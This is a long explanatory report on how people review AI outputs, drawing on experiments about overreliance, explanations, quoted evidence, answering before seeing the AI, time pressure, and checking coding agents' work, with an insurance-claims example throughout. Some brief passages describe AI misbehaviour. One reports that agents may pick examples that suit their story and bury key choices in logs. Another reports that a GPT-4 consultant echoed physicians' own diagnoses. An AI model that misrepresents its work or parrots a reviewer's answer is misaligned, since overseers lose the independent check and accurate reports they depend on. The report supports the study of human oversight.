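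In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. How much they over-relied on the AI depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to check. Many earlier explanations may have failed to reduce overreliance because they did not save people enough work.

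A simple version of this account fits in one line. Let *q* be the assessor's estimate of the chance that a draft is wrong, *L* the time she would give to avoid approving a wrong draft, and *k* the time a check takes. If a check always finds the error, checking is worthwhile when

*q·L > k*

Suppose she believes that 5% of drafts are wrong and would spend an hour to avoid approving a wrong one. Checking a draft is then worth three minutes of her time. If she needs six minutes to find and read the second insurer's policy, she will skip the check. An explanation that links to the exact clause might reduce the check to one minute, and then she will do it.

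But an explanation also affects *q*. If a fluent paragraph convinces her that only 1% of such drafts are wrong, a check is worth only 36 seconds to her, and she will skip even the one-minute check. The explanation helps only if it reduces the work of checking by more than it reduces her suspicion.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify that the answer is correct. An explanation can be clear, and can even describe accurately how the AI reached its answer, without making the answer verifiable. "The first insurer pays because its cover takes priority" is clear, but the assessor can't tell from it whether the cover does take priority. Fok and Weld also argued that most decisions people make with AI advice don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. For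 example, no explanation lets a loan officer verify today that a borrower will repay in five years.

The effort of checking explains why reviewers skip checks, but it doesn't explain every failure of review. The Greek teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment could check the mark with almost no effort, and they still left part of the error in place.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students that partly test these ideas. Two used visual puzzles in which students had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes, and the other used LSAT questions.

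In the first, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. They got 37% right alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which left their accuracy almost unchanged at 49%.

In the second, 100 students each solved ten puzzles, and those who had AI help saw six right answers and four wrong ones. Students without help got 25% right. The groups that saw the AI's answer got between 54% and 61%, and adding a written explanation, a heat map or the probability of each option made no significant difference. Students who saw written explanations corrected 16% of the AI's errors, while those who saw probabilities corrected 38%. That gap is large, but with 20 students in each group it could be due to chance.

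The LSAT questions gave a very different result. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, again six right and four wrong, to 80 students:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

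Students who saw the model's explanations accepted its right answers and corrected its wrong ones more often, and they were the only ones who did better than the AI's 60%. The probabilities were of little use, partly because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

The contrast could arise because explanations of LSAT arguments are easier to verify. An LSAT question contains everything needed to check the argument, and both the question and the explanation are in words. To check a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle, a student has to translate each sentence back into shapes and positions. But the experiments also used different models, whose explanations and probabilities differed in quality, and Cohen and colleagues say they can't separate these causes.

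Students did significantly worse with the human experts' explanations, which came from Bansal and colleagues' study, than with the model's explanations of the same questions. Even where a task allows checking, then, how much an explanation helps depends greatly on how it is written. Bansal and colleagues had found no significant benefit from explanations on LSAT questions, so an insurer can't assume that explanations will help just because its claims are about written rules.

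The display can greatly change how much review helps. If these rates stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, students who saw only its answers would improve on the AI if it erred on more than about 58% of questions. With the model's explanations, that threshold would fall to about 19%, which is still far too high for reviewing a system that errs on 5%.

### Search results and quotations

Unlike an explanation, evidence leaves reviewers to draw their own conclusions. It should help by saving them the work of finding the relevant material. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested whether evidence helps in this way without also persuading reviewers of wrong answers.

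Raters in the study judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. For the same task, an AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Because the assistant produced these parts separately, the researchers could show different parts to different groups of raters.

They first used the assistant's confidence to divide the sentences, as in the previous section. Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right on 87.7% and the majority vote of unaided raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the assistant was right on only 60.5% and the majority vote on 71.3%. Those were the sentences to leave to human raters, and the question was what help to give those raters.

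Nine groups each used a different display and a tenth worked without help, with an average of 72 people per group. Only one display significantly improved accuracy on those 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed the search results with the selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, raters with this display were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters (64% against 62%).

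Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, the highest of any display. But when the verdict was wrong, these raters did significantly worse than unaided raters, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also made people over-rely on the assistant. Search results without the selected quotations neither helped nor harmed, possibly because raters ignored them.

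The quotations probably worked because the assistant was better at finding material than at judging it. Its verdict on these sentences was wrong about 40% of the time, but the passages it found could still be accurate and relevant. The best display therefore depends on which cases reach the reviewer. Showing a verdict does less damage on cases where the AI is nearly always right than on cases sent to a person because the AI was unsure.

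Jain and colleagues then gave the 280 sentences to raters who saw quotations and the rest to the assistant. This combination was right on 91.3% of all sentences, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. The researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so both figures may be too high. Some of the raters who saw quotations had also taken part in the earlier experiments, so practice may account for part of their advantage.

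The benefit did not last into a later round with the same pool of raters. Their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences. The full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, now made raters significantly less accurate than no help. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers have to keep adapting the help as people improve. This suggests that the insurer's new assessors may gain more from selected passages than experienced ones do, and that the insurer should repeat any comparison of displays after a few months.

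### When a prediction drowns out the evidence

Even if evidence alone helps an insurer's assessor, a study of intensive-care patients gives little reason to expect the assessor to use that evidence to correct a misleading verdict shown with it. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to each review ten past cases and rate their concern about each patient. They describe the results in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

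All participants saw the patients' vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the case, they also saw the predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations on the data relevant to the patient's condition, both or neither. The researchers chose a mix of cases on which the algorithm did well, moderately or badly. They call this method joint activity testing because it measures people and the technology together at different levels of the technology's performance.

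Performance here meant how much more concerned participants were about emergency patients than about other patients. Compared with having no AI, participants did 53–67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96–120% worse with the most misleading ones. A fall of 100% means they were equally concerned about both groups, and a larger fall means they were more concerned about the non-emergency patients.

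Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that it "swept everything else away". Nurses working without AI had easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm got wrong, and they lost that advantage when they saw the prediction.

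Annotations without a prediction had the same effects, but weaker. They helped somewhat when the algorithm was right and did some harm when it was wrong, whereas Jain and colleagues found no harm from quotations. The difference may arise because highlighting conveys part of the algorithm's assessment. It draws a nurse's attention to some readings and away from others, such as a slow rise in heart rate that the algorithm missed.

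Morey and colleagues report that participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions, and do not attribute the errors to lack of effort. If lack of effort was not the cause, making the evidence easier to check would not have been enough. Most participants were undergraduates, and twelve licensed nurses are too few to show whether experienced nurses would be better at resisting wrong predictions, although the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience.

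### Evidence that people look for themselves

Reviewers might treat evidence more critically if they found it themselves. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelance workers 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated the probability of each of two possible answers, read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, and gave a new estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, before giving a final estimate. They knew that the AI's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and in fact 75% were right.

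Half the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The list did not help. Participants who had it got 73% of the answers right, compared with 74% for the others, and neither group did better than the AI. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

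After their research, people became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Many seem to have assumed an answer was right because they found nothing that contradicted it. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. But some of the increase may have been reasonable. Suppose 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for half of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident in an answer and finds no contradiction should then be 86% confident. Even without bias, she would become more confident in the wrong answers whose errors her search missed.

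A group that did the same research without seeing the AI's answer would help to separate these explanations, but the researchers' group had only ten people. They averaged 73%, about the same as those with the AI, although two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study. Whatever the cause, if an assessor reports that she looked for errors and found none, an insurer shouldn't treat this as strong evidence that the draft is right. The strength of the evidence depends on how often her search would have found an error if there had been one.

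### Arguments for both answers

If people look mainly for support for the AI's answer, showing them the case against it might help. A longer version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which 192 people each answered four difficult questions with help from the chatbot GPT-3.5. Before talking to it, half of them read two arguments written by a language model, one for each possible answer.

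Those who read the arguments got 73% right, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone got 75%. The arguments did make people less inclined to adopt the AI's answer. In an unplanned analysis, people who read them were more accurate on the questions the AI had got wrong, with no matching loss on the questions it had got right.

This is the pattern a reviewer needs, but the evidence for it is thin. Each participant saw only one question that the AI had answered wrongly in earlier testing. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of those 192 cases, but in 20 of the 72 the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation. People who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall than those who did not. They were less confident in the AI, which was usually right.

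Other studies found less benefit. One of Jain and colleagues' displays showed two versions of the assistant's full output, arguing for opposite verdicts. It didn't make raters over-rely on the assistant, but it didn't improve their accuracy either, even when the assistant's own verdict was right. Raters had twice as much text to read as with any other display, and may have given up on reading it.

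Letting people question the AI is another way to expose weaknesses in its answer. A 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that on factual questions, longer conversations more often ended in wrong answers. People may have done well mainly by answering what they knew and accepting the model's answer otherwise. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning the model does harm. But an insurer shouldn't assume that an assessor will question the AI effectively just because there is a chat window beside the draft.

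A counter-argument is most useful where the AI is often wrong. Suppose showing one raises the assessor's catch rate from 40% to 55% and her false override rate from 3% to 5%. On the 100 double-cover claims, she corrects four or five more errors and wrongly overrides one or two more correct drafts. On the other 900, she corrects three more errors and wrongly overrides about 18 more correct drafts. The insurer should show her the counter-argument only on the double-cover claims.

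### A rule for choosing

The evidence suggests showing reviewers whatever lets them recognise a wrong output with the least work, and leaving out anything that only makes the output more convincing. To apply this, the insurer can take each kind of claim in its error profile and ask what an assessor would need to see to know that a draft was wrong.

For a double-cover claim, she would have to see what each policy says about the order of payment. The screen should show both clauses word for word, with links to the pages they come from. A paragraph on why the first insurer pays adds little to that and may persuade her not to read the clauses. Because the system errs so often on these claims, there is also a case for leaving its decision off the screen, at least until she has made her own. (The next section takes up that choice.)

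Some claims raise a question that no passage settles, such as whether a long course of physiotherapy was medically necessary. An assessor can't easily verify an explanation on these claims. A confidence score could still help her decide which drafts to send to a specialist, provided that the insurer has corrected the score and found that it separates right drafts from wrong ones among claims of that kind. If it doesn't separate them, it is better to leave the score out.

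The experiments suggest that following the rule helps, but they don't guarantee it. In most of them, the AI was wrong on a quarter to half of the items, and the participants were students or people recruited online. No one has shown that quotations would help experienced assessors catch more errors when only one draft in twenty is wrong. Assessors may stop reading the quotations after weeks of seeing them agree with the draft.

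Evidence can also look complete when it isn't. If the claims system overlooked the second policy when it wrote the draft, it will probably leave that policy out of the passages it displays, and the assessor will see only quotations that support the wrong decision. The insurer can estimate how often this happens by sampling wrong drafts and counting how many displayed the passage that mattered. For kinds of claim where that passage is often missing, ordinary software could bring up a fixed set of documents, such as every policy the patient holds, whether or not the system used them.

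## Choose when the reviewer sees the AI's answer

When an assessor opens a double-cover claim, she could see the system's draft at once, or only after entering her own answer about which policy pays first. The order matters because after reading a plausible answer, she can't easily tell what she would have decided without it.

Researchers call designs that make a person think before accepting an answer "cognitive forcing". *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where people use checklists and pauses to interrupt quick judgements. For example, a doctor might have to consider a second diagnosis before accepting the first.

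Three common ways to time the AI's answer are to have the reviewer answer first and revise her answer after seeing the AI's, to make her wait a fixed time before the AI's answer appears, and to show it only if she asks. All three are based on the assumption that people usually follow a general rule, such as "the system is normally right", and examine a particular answer only when something prompts them to.

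### Choosing ingredients with an AI's help

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested all three variants on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and picked a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one.

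Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to remove.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
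| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right choices, but people without AI still did much better on the same meals. Overall accuracy barely changed, and the averages imply that people with forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have picked the right ingredient 75% of the time, more often than either group.

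The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports cognitive forcing in general but does not show that answering first is the best form of it.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted their design less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. An insurer that chooses the screen its assessors prefer could therefore choose the one that lets the most errors through.

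Buçinca and colleagues also split participants into two halves by "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% in the half who enjoyed it more. In the other half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But the two halves improved almost equally at picking the ingredient alone. Only the half who enjoyed demanding thought more trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less.

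Forcing designs do not always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

### Experts who answer before the AI

Experts might use their own first answer differently from non-experts, because they have more reason to defend it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own.

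The AI displayed a red flag when it was at least 60% confident that a finding was present. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing them. The difference came mainly from non-urgent findings. The two groups were nearly equal on critical findings, perhaps because radiologists examined those more carefully whatever the AI showed.

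Those who answered first hardly used the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 judgements, and kept about 95% of the judgements the AI disagreed with. They also rated the AI as less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

On the findings where the right answer was least disputed, answering before seeing the AI's answer raised radiologists' accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. If those differences held generally, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI erred on more than a third of cases, and this AI erred on about 6% of all findings. The differences are uncertain because the study had so few radiologists, but they suggest that making people answer first for every case could do more harm than good when the AI is accurate.

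A larger trial found little difference between the two orders when the AI was good. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either from the start of a written case or after answering alone. On a combined score for reasoning, diagnosis and next steps, physicians who had the AI from the start averaged 85%, and those who answered first averaged 82% after consulting it, up from 75% before. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but on diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who had the AI from the start did significantly better, by about nine points. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) likewise reports that diagnoses became more accurate whether physicians used an AI during their own reasoning or after it.

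In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. Although the AI was told to analyse the case independently, it repeated all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time in a sample of 58 cases, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. When the AI went first, all three of its diagnoses matched a physician's only 3% of the time. An AI that has read the reviewer's answer can no longer give an independent second opinion. The insurer should therefore have the system write its draft before the assessor answers, or at least without access to her answer.

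### An AI that gets steadily worse

In these experiments the AI's accuracy stayed the same, but *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether answering first protects people when a good system breaks down. In the study, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal.

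Participants read beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but were not told that it would get worse. Its recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw each recommendation before listening. The other half listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, and could revise both after seeing the recommendation.

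Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Participants did worse than the AI in the first block. In the later blocks they did better than the AI but worse than people's unaided first answers, so the arrangement failed one of the two standards of success in every block.

Answering first did not help. In the last block, participants who had answered first were right 52% of the time after seeing the recommendation, compared with 65% for those who saw it before listening. The change across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but with only 24 people in each, the gap in the last block alone could be due to chance. These results are not enough to conclude that answering first does harm.

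The first answers did not become significantly less accurate. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants who switched to its answer gave up a right answer they had already worked out.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 37.5% said it had become less reliable, and that share was no higher among those who had answered first.

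### Doubting oneself before the AI

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. By the third block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer had become significantly less confident in their first answers, although those answers were about as good as before. Trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth block. The AI's advertised accuracy of 96% may have led participants to take each disagreement as their own error.

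That would have been a sensible inference from what they had been told. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time by herself and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, with unrelated errors. If they disagree, either the AI is right and she is wrong (0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192), or the reverse (0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032). The first is six times as likely, so she should switch. But if the AI is actually right only half the time, she is right in 80% of their disagreements. Having her own answer doesn't help if she misjudges how accurate the AI is.

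Other evidence fits the idea that self-doubt leads people to switch. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with visual puzzles, people's odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer were 42% lower for each additional point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale. This doesn't show that doubt causes bad decisions, because people who are unsure often have good reason to take advice. Schlicker and colleagues describe their explanation as tentative.

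Their experiment was an extreme test because reliability collapsed within 40 recordings, whereas a real system might get worse slowly or only for some patients. The blocks always came in the same order, so the effects of falling reliability can't be fully separated from those of practice or tiredness, although the stable first answers suggest that tiredness was not the main cause. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. The mismatch may have confused people instead, so that block's results do not show the effect of unreliable recommendations alone.

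First answers could still help an organisation detect such a failure, even if the people giving them don't notice it. With the accuracies in the example above, the physician and the AI should disagree on about two recordings in ten. If the AI's accuracy fell to 50%, they would disagree on about five in ten, and if it fell to zero, on about eight. Software that stores the first answers can count these disagreements, which a physician concentrating on heart sounds may not do. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers, rather than the treating physician, should monitor systems for malfunctions.

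In the earlier claims example, an assessor and the system would disagree on about 11% of claims. If the rate rose to 25% after an update, the insurer would know that something had changed, and a specialist could check a sample of the disagreements to find out what.

### A traffic light beside the advice

Another approach is to show the AI's answers immediately but flag those that need a closer look. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), whose earlier trial in Pakistan planted errors in ChatGPT's advice, tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians to diagnose six written cases with or without a "nudge", a prompt that steers people's attention without limiting their choices. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each case, and three of the six recommendations contained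 deliberate, clinically significant errors.

The nudge showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes, and a coloured light beside each recommendation. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models from different companies rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

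Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because the score covered both sound and flawed advice, whereas Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs improved results only when the AI was wrong. But the overall score doesn't show whether physicians caught more of the planted errors or made better use of the sound advice. The trial also tested both parts of the nudge together, so the benefit could have come from either.

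The light depends on ratings from other models, which may spot errors that researchers insert more easily than errors a model makes itself, because models often make the same mistakes. One of the three models rating the advice was GPT-5.1, from the same family as the model that gave it. If all three misread the order of payment the same way the claims system did, the light beside a wrong draft would be green. An insurer should test such a light on its system's real errors before showing it to assessors.

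### Ten seconds per image

Reviewers often have too little time to think about each AI answer, no matter when they see it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they assessed the same images again, this time with an AI's prediction. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

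On average, the AI reduced the error in the experts' estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had one.

The researchers also counted how often the AI led experts to the wrong side of 25%, the level of tumour cells that one kind of genetic test requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7%, an expert moved from the right side to the wrong side, matching a wrong prediction from the AI. In 29 others, a right prediction corrected an expert's earlier mistake. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though it made the average estimate more accurate.

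The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including the many where the AI was right, so experts must have followed the AI in more than 7% of the cases where it was wrong. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice. No group repeated the task without AI to show how often experts would cross the 25% line anyway.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, as there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. But the experts' average error in those cases was larger with the countdown, at 28 percentage points compared with 19 points without it. They also gave the AI's prediction more weight when they had less time. Nineteen cases in each group are too few to measure either effect precisely, and Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists at work usually feel pressure from a backlog of cases rather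 than a countdown.

An assessor with sixty claims left and an hour to go could treat a required first answer as a formality, entering anything just to see the AI's draft. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory checks can take up scarce time, become "ceremonial" or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. The insurer can detect rushed answers by checking whether first answers become faster and less accurate late in the day.

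### Why the results differ

The experiments on cognitive forcing disagree less than they seem to, because they used different tasks and measured different things.

| Study | Task | AI's errors | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Pick an ingredient from a picture | A steady 25% | Fewer errors followed, same overall accuracy |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Find abnormalities in X-rays | About 6% | Less agreement with the AI, right or wrong |
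| Everett and colleagues | Diagnose written cases | None planted | No clear difference in overall score |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Classify heart sounds | Rising from 10% to 100% | No protection |

None of the four found that forcing people to think first made their decisions more accurate overall. Buçinca and colleagues did find a benefit in cases where the AI was wrong, and Fogliato and colleagues found a smaller one in such cases. An insurer that cares mostly about catching the AI's errors may accept a small loss of accuracy on other claims, but one that counts all mistakes equally has little reason to make assessors answer first on claims the system handles well.

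Buçinca and colleagues' results differ from Schlicker and colleagues', perhaps partly because people could check the answers more easily in the first study. Someone who looked again at a picture of a meal could often see the ingredient the AI had missed. A participant who had heard a faint murmur could replay the recording but had nothing more conclusive to consult. Answering first is more likely to help when the reviewer can return to clear evidence after a disagreement, as an assessor can when both policies are in the file.

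How people respond when the AI disagrees with them also matters. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists nearly always kept their first answers, so they avoided some of the AI's errors but lost much of its help. Many of Schlicker and colleagues' participants gave up right answers. Part of this difference may be due to experience, since the radiologists typically had nine years of it and nearly half of Schlicker and colleagues' participants reported none, and part may be due to the advertised accuracy of 96%. The quiz teams described earlier, who also answered first, mostly avoided both problems.

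### Time, skill and what to do about disagreements

Answering first probably takes longer, though perhaps not much longer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who consulted the AI from the start took 631 seconds per case. Those who answered first and followed the instructions throughout took 723 seconds, about 15% longer. Fogliato and colleagues found no measurable difference, but their radiologists' speeds varied too much to rule one out.

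Answering first could add much more work for the insurer than it did in the two studies, where the person had to work through the case either way. Suppose an assessor needs 15 minutes to decide a claim from scratch but only five to check a draft. Answering first would add about 167 hours across all 1,000 claims, or about 17 hours if limited to the 100 double-cover claims.

Even on those claims, she doesn't have to decide everything before she sees the draft. The screen could show her both policies, ask which one pays first, and then reveal the draft. She would need to read both policies anyway to check the draft properly, so the question adds little work and makes sure she reads them.

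Answering first may also help assessors keep the skills they need for checking. Schlicker and colleagues suggest this could justify the extra time, but they did not test it. For the kinds of claim where assessors answer first, the insurer might no longer need to keep them in practice by setting aside claims without drafts, as suggested earlier.

The insurer then has to decide what happens when the assessor and the draft disagree. Asking her to reconsider by herself risks repeating the mistake that Schlicker and colleagues' participants made. It would be safer to keep her first answer on record and show her the policy clauses and the system's accuracy on that kind of claim. An assessor who knows the system is right only 70% of the time on double-cover claims has much less reason to change her answer than one who has heard that it is right 95% of the time. If the clauses don't settle the matter,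 the claim can go to a specialist, who should see both answers without being told which came from the system.

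## Review long work done by AI agents

An assessor can compare a draft with a claim file in a few minutes, but an AI agent, which carries out many steps towards a goal by itself, can hand over hours of work at once. Suppose the insurer asks an agent to build its error profile. The agent merges the records of claims, policies and appeals, decides what counts as a wrong draft, discards incomplete files, calculates error rates and recommends whether to keep human review. It then gives an analyst at the insurer four pages and a chart.

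Small error rates add up over a long run. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, assuming its errors are independent and it never corrects them. Real agents notice and fix many of their mistakes, particularly those that stop a program from running. The mistakes that remain tend to be ones that gave the agent no sign of a problem.

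Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), which presents a tool for supervising agents' data analysis, warns that an agent may misread data, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that suit its story, and that none of this is apparent in the final output. The choices that matter are buried in hundreds of lines of logs, and reading them all could take the analyst at least as long as doing the work. The British innovation charity Nesta notes that teams take longer to validate an agent's findings when they have not explored the problem themselves.

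The analyst may therefore miss a *silent defect*, a mistake that causes no error message or failed test. She may also overlook choices that determine the result without being mistakes.

### Silent defects in programming

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to each build six small functions with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two of the tasks, code with a silent defect in two, and code that visibly failed in two. Each function had to pass automatic checks before participants could hand it over, but they knew the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

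The researchers recorded what participants typed, tested and looked at, as well as their heart rate. After each task, participants rated their confidence in the solution and how thoroughly they had checked it.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Nearly all of them had done some checking beyond the automatic checks. The 43 misses arose as follows:

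| What the participant did | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Ran only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In the first three rows, which cover about four fifths of the misses, participants never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In one task, for example, the agent had to add up each member's charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges, but its code ignored refunds too. Rerunning the supplied example gave the right total, and so did a test with a cancelled charge, which the code handled correctly. To expose the defect, a participant had to run a test with a refund, such as a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund. The total should be zero, but the defective code would give $50.

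Many participants instead asked the agent, in general terms, to check its own code. This adds no independent view of what might be wrong, even though it looks like verification.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks when they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time on the repair, so the gap overstates the value of looking longer. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect (62% against 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking. Neither gaze nor heart rate reliably distinguished the defects they fixed from those they missed.

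Skill in the subject seemed to matter more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than others. An Anthropic analysis of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, similarly found that people who know the subject recover from errors more easily.

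Halfway through, participants learned which of their first three solutions had failed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely than before to run extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence.

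These were short exercises with planted defects, and some participants thought the stakes were too low to justify much effort, so they might try harder at work. But two thirds of the agent's first attempts were defective, far more than a good agent would produce. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so 39% may be optimistic.

### A check that could fail

A check is informative only if defective work is less likely to pass it than sound work. Let *e* be the chance that the work has a particular defect, and *s* the chance that work with the defect passes the check. If sound work always passes, the chance of a defect after a pass is

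*e·s/(e·s + 1 − e)*

Suppose *e* is 20%. If the analyst reruns an example that the defect doesn't affect, *s* is 1, so the chance of a defect stays at 20% no matter how many times they rerun it. If the work passes a test that defective work passes only one time in ten, the chance falls to 2.4%.

The insurer's error profile could easily contain such a defect. To sort claims by kind, the agent's program matches each claim to the patient's policies. A patient with two insurers has two policies, so each double-cover claim becomes two rows in the merged table. The program therefore counts the 100 double-cover claims and their 30 errors twice. It finds 80 errors in 1,100 claims instead of 50 in 1,000, and reports an error rate of 7.3% when the true rate is 5%.

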